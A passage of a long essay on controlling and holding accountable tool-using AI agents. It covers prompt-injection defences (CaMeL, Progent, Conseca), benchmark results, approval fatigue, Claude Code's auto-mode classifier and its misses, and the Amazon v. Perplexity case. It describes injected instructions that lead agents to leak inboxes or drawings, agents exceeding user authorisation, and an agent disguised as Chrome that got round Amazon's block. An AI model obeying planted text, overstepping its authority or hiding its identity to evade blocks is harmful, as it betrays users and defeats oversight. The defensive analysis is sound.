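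Lampson's condition for deterrence helps to explain these admissions. In a 2008 report summarised by Hystad, the Norwegian health inspectorate listed the low risk of discovery and punishment among the causes of poor access control. Suppose that reviewers check a random 2% of overrides and recognise every improper one they check. Someone who looks improperly once then has a 2% chance of being caught, while someone who does it 20 times has a 33% chance of being caught at least once. Even weak review can catch a habitual snooper who keeps the same login for years, but it does little to deter someone who looks only once.

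Logging can also deter people from reading records they should read. About 5% of Andresen and Aasland's respondents had at least once avoided reading something they ought to have read because the system would trace it to them. In the Oslo survey, 14.7% agreed at least somewhat that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they should have. A doctor who avoids a record for this reason may put the patient in more danger than one who opens it out of curiosity.

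### The same conditions for an AI agent

A hospital issues its clinicians' logins, and a reviewer can trace emergency access to a particular person who still works there. But an AI agent may exist for only one task, so the reviewer must first identify its principal, who also bears any sanction.

The hospital employs the clinician, controls the record and keeps the log, so it can grant the override and judge it afterwards. The food company can let its purchasing agent depart from its own allow-list, but it cannot grant an override on the distributor's systems, and each firm holds only part of the record of what happened. The audit logic suits this situation better than break-the-glass access because it needs no common gatekeeper. It still needs logs that neither firm can falsify and an auditor whose questions both firms will answer.

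The number of overrides could be a bigger problem for companies using AI agents than for hospitals. If a list covers 98% of an agent's steps, as assumed earlier, a company whose agents complete 1,000 tasks of 50 steps a day would have 1,000 exceptions to review daily. That is nearly twice as many as Sørlandet, which has 6,576 users. Having people approve each exception beforehand would be just as much work, and users of AI agents tire of approval prompts. Because exceptions cluster, the company could review each new supplier once instead of checking every step that involves it.

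A firm could also apply Povey's rule and allow overrides only for actions that somebody can reverse. Across a trust boundary, reversal depends on the other firm's consent. If the distributor accepts cancellations within 24 hours, the purchasing agent could order the motor at once and leave a buyer a day to object. It could not send the engineering drawings under this rule, because nobody can reverse the disclosure.

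## Written policies and approval prompts for tool-using agents

An action that nobody can reverse, such as sending out the engineering drawings, needs a check before it happens. That check usually sits between the agent's language model and its tools. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments (for example, a payment tool with an amount and an account number), and other software carries it out. A policy layer intercepts the call, compares the tool, arguments and context with its rules, and then allows the call, refuses it or holds it until a person decides. A refusal normally goes back to the model with a reason, so the agent can try something else.

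Surapani and colleagues argue that software should decide whether to allow each tool call, because a valid credential identifies the agent but doesn't show whether its principal wanted the action.

### Prompt injection and how researchers measure it

Most recent policy designs respond to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a supplier's quotation. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. The task is to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on the messaging service Slack. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. An unprotected agent may do both, and the user may never notice because the summary arrives as expected.

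Surapani and colleagues describe this as borrowed authority. The outsider has no right to read the inbox, but the agent does, and it uses the user's permission on the outsider's behalf. Security researchers call an intermediary misled this way a confused deputy.

The standard test is *AgentDojo* (2024), which simulates workplaces, bank accounts, Slack channels and travel services. It includes 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Researchers run the tasks with and without planted instructions. They measure attack success, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and task completion, the share of the user's tasks that the agent finishes. Both matter because a defence could stop every attack by refusing every task.

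*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that the benchmark is flawed because the planted text sometimes overwrites information the task needs. For example, an agent told to pay a bill opens the file and finds the attacker's message where the bill should be, so it can't complete the task under any defence. The paper's results also show that a crude defence can make an agent complete far fewer tasks. Under attack, an agent running on the model GPT-4o completed 60.9% of tasks with no defence, 69.9% when the software kept repeating the user's request, and only 32.0% with a detector that looks for injected text.

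### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from 2025, keeps all outside data away from the model that decides what to do, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program containing every tool call the task may need. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside data and extracts what the program asks for. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the policy before each call.

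Suppose the food company asks its purchasing agent to get quotes from six suppliers and order the cheapest motor. The program requests the quotes, has the second model extract the prices, compares them and places an order. If one quote contains an instruction to send back the engineering drawings, they are not sent, because the program has no step that sends drawings. Outside data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add new branches.

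It can still corrupt the values that pass through the program, such as a price or a delivery address. CaMeL's policies deal with this. For example, a policy might block an email containing anything derived from private data if the recipient has no right to read that data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo they extended to groups of agents, using five underlying models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The tests did not use CaMeL's policies, so the improvement came entirely from separating the plan from the data. CaMeL completes somewhat fewer tasks than an undefended agent, though *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls its performance on AgentDojo comparable.

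The guarantee does not automatically extend to agents that delegate to one another, even if each runs CaMeL, because the receiving agent cannot tell which parts of a request came from an untrusted source. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore send instructions and outside data through separate channels, which reduced attack success to 0.0%. This lowers task completion somewhat further, but less with more capable models. It also requires every agent to follow the same protocol. The food company can require this of its own agents, but it cannot make the distributor's sales agent label its messages honestly, so it has to treat everything from that agent as untrusted.

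### Progent: rules that cannot loosen unnoticed

Progent checks an agent's tool calls against a list of rules without changing the agent itself. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids the call. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information.

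That model could itself fall for planted instructions, so Progent checks its proposals by logic. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that a policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and an expansion otherwise. A solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, looks for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. If there is none, the change takes effect at once. If there is one, somebody has to approve the change. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink.

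In the to-do example, the initial policy allows the agent only to search for the colleague's email. The email shows that the agent also needs to read recent messages, look up the user's Slack name and post there. Allowing these actions expands the policy, so it requires approval. Once the agent has found the name, the policy narrows so that the agent can post only to that user. The planted line may lead the rule-writing model to propose forwarding the inbox, but this is another expansion and cannot take effect without approval.

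With GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that task completion stayed about the same on both. In these tests, the software approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. In a separate test with a human reviewer, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

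*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on a correct and complete policy, and people writing policies by hand often fail to produce one. The solver can prove that a change adds no permissions, but not that the original permissions were right. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust.

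### Conseca: a policy for each task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a simpler system called Conseca. A language model writes a policy once, before the agent starts, using the user's request and context that the developer has marked as trusted, such as file names and colleagues' addresses. This model never sees the contents of emails or files. Each rule includes a plain-language reason that a person can review, and ordinary software enforces the rules.

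For the task "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", the model allowed Alice's agent to send email only from her account, only to addresses at work, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbade deleting email, since the task did not require it. A fixed policy would have to allow or forbid deletion for every task, including clearing out an inbox.

Conseca was tested on 20 office tasks, with five runs of each. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Tasks failed under Conseca mainly because it blocked small steps that were not strictly needed, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the agent was too basic to find another way.

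The security test was limited to one planted email with instructions for the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one where the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails.

| Design | Attack success, without and with | Task completion, without and with |
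|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 12.9% and 0.2% (extended AgentDojo) | Somewhat lower with CaMeL |
| Progent | 39.9% and 1.0% (AgentDojo); 70.3% and 3.9% (ASB) | About the same |
| Conseca | No rate; one planted email, blocked in all tasks but one | 14.0 and 12.0 of 20 tasks |

The tests used different models and tasks, and Shi and colleagues left two of AgentDojo's attacks out of theirs, so the rows are not a ranking.

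### The trade-off in 2026

The original tests mostly used attacks written in advance, but an actual attacker can change the text after a failure. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that adapt in this way, and found that the fixed tests often made defences look much safer than they were. One detector had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent remained effective against the adaptive ones. Most of the ten either made the agent complete considerably fewer tasks or left it insecure.

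This favours defences that restrict what an agent can do over those that try to recognise bad text. A detector has to classify every new wording correctly, whereas a rule against emailing strangers works the same way however the email is worded.

The underlying models have also become harder to trick. In Progent's tests, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 39.9% of the time with GPT-4o but only 6.8% with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a July 2026 test in which the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, so the comparison between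 companies deserves some caution. Even so, a policy adds much less protection against injection to some models than to others.

### When the next step comes from the data

Policies work least well when the agent has to learn what to do during the task. Ma and colleagues divide tasks by how much the user leaves open. A user may specify everything ("pay €4,000 to this account"), leave the details to a document ("pay the attached invoice"), or leave the action open ("do what the supplier's email asks"). Attacks succeeded far more often when the action was open. Such a request provides no independent standard for the policy to enforce, because the user has asked the agent to follow the email's instructions.

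CaMeL's planning model writes its program before anyone reads the email, so it cannot include a step that only the email reveals. An unknown name is less of a problem, because the program for the replacement motor could search the web for a distributor and put whatever name it finds into the order. But if the sales agent replies that the buyer must first check the fit with an online tool, the program has no step for that. The planning model could try to add a branch for every request a supplier might make, but nobody can write a complete list of those requests.

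Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the same limit in Conseca. Its policy model cannot predict which actions to allow for a request such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". It can either refuse most of them or allow so much that the agent can also follow instructions in a planted email. Their 20 tasks hardly measure the effect of this limit. The only task that involved answering urgent emails failed even without a policy, because it took the agent more than 100 actions.

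Progent can complete these tasks, but only by requesting approval for new permissions. An email can prompt such a request both when the agent needs to post on Slack and when an attacker wants it to forward the inbox. The solver classifies both requests as expansions but cannot determine which is legitimate, so whoever approves them must decide.

### What happens when the user has to approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users by default for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%.

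Most of the prompts were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But people who keep seeing harmless prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a user who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and saves a lot of effort. Many users go further and turn the prompts off, which is the drift towards broad permissions that Lampson described. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts disabled.

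To measure approval fatigue directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own code, and people with something to lose might read more carefully. Even so, the decline within a session is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

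Progent's perfect score with a human reviewer relied on a user with strong security awareness, who Shi and colleagues assumed would refuse to add a malicious address to the list of recipients. The testers were closer to Progent's careless user, for whom attack success was 1.0%. Fatigue would therefore raise attack success only slightly on that benchmark, because the initial policy, which the model wrote from the user's request alone, had already removed most of the danger, reducing attack success to 2.5% without any later changes.

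Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of these rejections must have been about the work rather than safety. But the difference suggests that the food company should ask its buyer one question about a new supplier, with the price and terms attached, instead of a dozen about separate messages and bookings.

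### A classifier in place of the user

Since 14 August 2026, most individual and team plans for Claude Code have defaulted to auto mode, in which a second language model approves or blocks actions. Anthropic describes three tiers. Tools that cannot change anything run without review. Edits to files within the project also run without review because the user can inspect and reverse them later, much as in Povey's scheme. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to the second model.

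The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to be overcautious, answers yes or no, and anything it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons about the case. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the data the agent has read. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps text planted in the data from reaching it. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, control returns to the user.

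Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's own employees and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above 17%.

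By adding the second stage, Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, almost 99% of tasks with 50 independent steps would be interrupted at least once, compared with about 18% at a rate of 0.4%.

Later results look better. In the study with testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six that auto mode had allowed, so adding a human reviewer who could also block commands would have raised the rate to just 89.6%. The safety firm Apollo Research attacked the classifier, and after Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In the Trajectory Labs test, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models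 succeeded in auto mode.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and people who choose auto mode may do different work, so the mode may not explain the whole difference. All of these comparisons come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

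### Permitted actions that are wrong in context

Auto mode's misses show where a better classifier may not be enough. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) may or may not want it to overwrite shared history. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as consent to the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct these errors, but found no change that did more good than harm.

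Progent has a related gap. It does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to favour one product among several valid ones. Progent would therefore allow the unwanted maintenance contract, and an approval prompt would not help because it would show the right payee and a plausible amount.

Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes that each action carry a record of the boundary it crosses, including who owns the destination, whether it is public, whose account the agent is using, and whether anyone can reverse the result. In a benchmark of 96 action traces expanded from 24 test cases, Wang's system was worse at deciding which actions to allow and which to send for review when it lacked this information. Wang also distinguishes approvals that can stop an action from those that only record it. A company whose agent runs on another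 firm's platform may get only the record, whatever its policy requires.

### Rules that the other side wrote

All of these designs enforce rules set by the agent's own side. Progent can stack policies from an organisation, a developer and a user in order of priority, but it has no layer for the distributor's policies. The distributor may forbid automated orders, limit the number of quotes a buyer can request, or treat any accepted quote as a binding contract. A call can follow every rule the food company has written and still break one of the distributor's.

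The agent could read the terms on the distributor's website, but they would count as outside data, just as a planted instruction would. Neither CaMeL's planning model nor auto mode's classifier receives them. The separation that prevents a stranger's email from directing the agent also prevents a supplier's legitimate rules from doing so, unless someone at the food company has read them and added them to the policy. Even then, the company can only tell its agent to respect those rules. Permission to use the distributor's systems must come from the distributor.

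## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission counts

Amazon refused that kind of permission to Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI agent. Customers kept using the agent in Amazon's shop, and Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. The case led to the first ruling by a US appeals court on how computer-misuse law applies to AI agents.

Comet runs on the user's own computer and works like an ordinary browser until the user gives its agent, the Assistant, a task. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The browser then carries them out on Amazon's site. The blog Educated Guesswork points out that such an agent uses the same links, buttons and forms as a person, so it works on a site whether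 or not the owner wants it there.

### How the dispute began

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) traces the dispute to November 2024. At that time, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. According to Amazon, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the shop until the two companies had settled terms. In August 2025, Amazon found the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser using the shop while the browser identified itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to identify the agent, so Amazon introduced a technical block. Kaba says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got round the block.

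A browser normally identifies itself to a site with a line of text called a user-agent string. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, found no published way for a site to recognise Comet.

### The "without authorization" test

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking law that carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization or beyond the authorization it had, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in damage.

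The Act does not define authorization, so courts have had to decide whose permission counts. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had messages sent on Facebook's site using logins that users had shared with it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Facebook. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even when users have consented, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized access.

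Later rulings narrowed the Act. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to see information does not break the Act by looking at it for an improper purpose. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorization. Ropes & Gray infers that the Act gives most protection to data behind a technical barrier, such as a login.

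The test is hard to apply to an agent like Comet's because its user can already get past the login. Customers are entitled to open their own accounts and may want help in using them. Amazon owns the servers, and its conditions of use, which customers accept, require agents to identify themselves. Both the user, who consents, and Amazon, which refuses, therefore have some claim to decide. At the appeal hearing, according to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. On that analogy, *Power Ventures* seems to apply. One could equally say that the user walks into the shop while Perplexity gives directions over the telephone, in which case Perplexity never enters Amazon's computers.

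### Two courts, two answers

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco called the question close but found that Amazon was likely to win, because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization. The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit* reports that she counted Amazon employees' investigation time towards the loss the Act requires. She issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. According to Search Engine Journal, it barred Perplexity from using any AI agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard* notes that the order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal.

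On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. It based its decision on the word "accesses" and did not reach the question of authorization. The judges found that only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon's servers. They also rejected the theory that Perplexity gained entry by using the Assistant as its tool, because receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not amount to entry. They decided that the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant itself could not be the intruder because the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the court regarded the Assistant as a tool, however advanced.

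The court supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were an intruder, customers who asked it to shop for them might be guilty of helping it. *Power Ventures* did not require a different result, because the court there had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers and had concentrated on authorization. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason.

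The ruling therefore leaves open whose permission counts, and it makes the outcome depend on where the software runs. Wilson Sonsini advises makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. A shopping agent that runs on its maker's servers might place the same order as Comet and still fall under *Power Ventures*. The food company would be in a weaker position than Perplexity. If it runs its own purchasing agent, the court's reasoning makes it the user, and so the party accessing the distributor's portal. If the distributor tells it to stop, the company can't argue that someone else accessed the portal.

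Comet's customers could have the same problem. In a comment on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, whose blog published it, quotes a footnote in which the court says Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. He asks whether Amazon could now sue those users. That would put the liability on the people who know least about how the agent works. The court also declined to say whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

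### From hacking law to contract

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's, the August ruling would lose its factual basis. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over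 AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). By 1 December, she had cut parts of the complaint but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray notes that after LinkedIn lost the appeal over public data in *hiQ*, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction in LinkedIn's favour.

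Amazon also used a technical block against Meta's new assistant, Muse, after Meta declined a September 2026 request to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon told reporters that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

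### Two lists with different authors

An agent in someone else's shop is subject to two allow-lists. Let *U* be the set of actions the user permits and *P* the set the platform permits. An agent that respects both can do only what lies in

*U* ∩ *P*.

The dispute over Comet is about actions that customers permit but Amazon does not, which are in *U* but outside *P*. Neither customers nor Amazon can settle it alone, because customers cannot grant rights over Amazon's servers and Amazon cannot decide what software runs on a customer's computer. Drafting the two lists more carefully would not help, because customers and Amazon may already have listed exactly what they want to permit.

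Amazon can enforce its own list only if agents' requests look different from people's, because any rule has to treat identical requests alike. Suppose 2% of 100,000 visits come from disguised agents, and a detector catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of human visits. The platform would block 1,600 agent visits and 980 human visits, so about 38% of the blocked visits would be from human customers. The platform would avoid this error if agents identified themselves. But if it refuses every agent that does so, their makers have a good reason to disguise them.

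### What each side has in its favour

Amazon's strongest argument is about security. Kaba cites reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, and another that it would visit a phishing site and then ask the user for their bank login. If a platform cannot recognise an agent, it cannot watch for attacks on the agent or restrict it when an attack starts. Kaba also objects that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details but disclaim responsibility for keeping them secure. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part.

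Amazon's commercial objections are weaker grounds for exclusion. Its letter says that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it does not offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Customers can judge whether they mind. Perplexity replied that Amazon was more interested in showing people advertisements and upselling to them (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* notes that Amazon had demonstrated its own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", in April 2025. Letting platforms exclude any agent they like would also let them exclude competitors.

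Perplexity argues that a user agent belongs to the user and acts only for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court and calls the ruling legally and technically correct. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the appeals court's view that a ban would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a young technology. Still, none of this justifies presenting Perplexity's browser as Chrome. A customer's right to send an agent does not include a right to disguise it, and the disguise makes it harder for Amazon to trace harm to whoever is responsible.

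Goldman warns that if contract terms can exclude agents, people may incur serious liability by failing to check the terms of every site they visit. But Goldman also thinks site owners need some power to refuse access so that they can fend off attacks, even though they will claim more power than they need.

### Access in exchange for accountability

A compromise would be to give agents a right of entry if they accept duties in return. Let *V* be the value of access to an agent's maker, *a* the chance that an agent gets in if it identifies itself, *d* the chance that it gets in disguised, and *f* the expected penalty for disguise. Identifying the agent pays when *aV* > *dV* − *f*, or

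*f* > (*d* − *a*)*V*.

If access is worth €100,000 and disguise works 90% of the time, the expected penalty must exceed €90,000 to deter disguise when the platform refuses every agent that identifies itself. If the platform admits 80% of identified agents, an expected penalty above €10,000 is enough. In Lampson's terms, when victims can trace only one offender in ten, the fine would have to be above €900,000 in the first case and above €100,000 in the second. A right of access therefore lowers the fine needed to deter disguise when enforcement is weak.

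Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) combines access rights with a duty of loyalty and a registry, whereas the Hawley–Murphy bill builds on the CFAA. In this model, access rights raise *a*. A registry gives a platform a named party to complain to or sue, which it lacks when a browser passes itself off as Chrome. It doesn't help trace agents that stay unregistered, but it gives platforms a reason to be more suspicious of them.

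The duty of loyalty would legally require an agent's maker to put the user's interests before its own. The maker would breach this duty if it took a commission from a seller and steered customers to a worse product, a harm that permission checks like Progent's miss. But the duty does not protect the platform, since a loyal agent might still reload a page thousands of times to catch a price cut. The platform would still need the power to limit or block agents for security reasons, and it is hard to decide whether a particular block serves security or keeps out a rival. If the platform decides alone, the right of access is worth little, but if it has to win a dispute before it can block anything, an attacker has time to do damage.

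The paper *Delegation Rights* (2026) relies on certified agents and divides responsibility among the agent's provider, the platform and the account holder. Certification requires more checking before access than a registry does, because a certificate is supposed to show that an agent meets some standard, while a registry entry shows only who is behind it. Platforms therefore have less reason to refuse a certified agent, and its provider risks losing the certificate if the agent misbehaves.

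Shavell's analysis suggests that each party should answer for the risks it controls, provided it can pay. Suppose the food company needs one motor and two arrive. If the buyer typed "two", the account holder should pay. If the agent misread the request, its provider should pay, and if the distributor's portal recorded one order twice, the platform should. Someone needs records from all three to tell these cases apart. Without such a division of responsibility, the August ruling leads a platform to hold its own customer responsible, even though that customer may have had no control over what went wrong.

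Certification also has drawbacks. A new model or tool can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so a certificate can go out of date, just as an allow-list entry can. Expensive tests would keep out small providers, much as Shavell's minimum asset requirements keep out small firms. If the large platforms ran the tests, they would regain the power to exclude competitors. Both the bill and the paper also depend on technical proof that the agent requesting access is the one registered or certified, because an agent can copy another agent's name in its user-agent string as easily as it can copy Chrome's.

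## Agent payments: signed mandates, spending limits and disputes

Card payments have combined prevention with accountability for decades, often between strangers. The buyer's bank (the issuer) and the seller's bank (the acquirer) may never have dealt with each other, but both follow the rules of a network such as Visa or Mastercard. Before a charge goes through, the issuer checks the card number and the available credit, compares the purchase with the cardholder's usual spending, and may ask for a one-time code. These checks miss some fraud because an issuer that refused every unusual purchase would lose customers.

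### How a chargeback works

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy $190 shoes online. The cardholder notices the charge and reports it. The issuer usually credits the $190 provisionally, chooses a reason code such as fraud or non-delivery, and sends the dispute through the network. The acquirer then takes the money back from the seller, which is called a chargeback, and often charges the seller a fee. The seller can accept the chargeback or contest it with evidence, such as an order confirmation or a delivery record. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides, and the loser normally pays the network's costs.

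In this case the seller would usually lose both the money and the shoes. If the issuer had authenticated the buyer during checkout, for instance with a code sent to the cardholder's phone, the issuer would normally bear the loss instead. If the seller has gone bankrupt, the acquirer has to pay. Acquirers therefore vet sellers and sometimes hold back part of their takings, which partly solves Shavell's problem of injurers who cannot pay. Networks also penalise sellers with too many disputes and can bar them from taking cards.

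Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Some of these come from cardholders who made the purchase but have forgotten it, regret it or are lying, so sellers also need proof that the buyer approved the order.

### What the user signs

That proof is harder to get when software places the order. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login, is now taking over AP2's standardisation. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that existing payment systems assume a person clicks "buy" on a trusted site.

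AP2's basic document is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what an agent may buy or pay. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed and whether the text has changed. PayPal describes the original version as having cart, intent and payment mandates. The current version, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Each can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, covering one particular order.

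| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks it | The seller | The credential provider, the network and the seller's payment processor |
| Open version | Acceptable items, quantities and sellers | Limits on amount, payee, card, dates, repeat use and total budget |
| Closed version | The order, signed by the seller | Payee, exact amount, card and a code that identifies the order |

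When the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the seller signs the resulting order. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, shows the user the order and the payment. The user approves both, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the closed mandates. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and receives a token for this purchase. The agent then passes the token and the checkout mandate to the seller. The seller compares the checkout mandate with the basket, its processor checks the payment, and each returns a signed receipt.

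If the user will be absent, they sign open mandates beforehand. These include the agent's public key, so a thief who copies a mandate cannot use it without the agent's secret key. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates itself. The seller and the credential provider then check that the order and the payment meet the user's conditions. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, either can return an error that brings the user back to approve the order.

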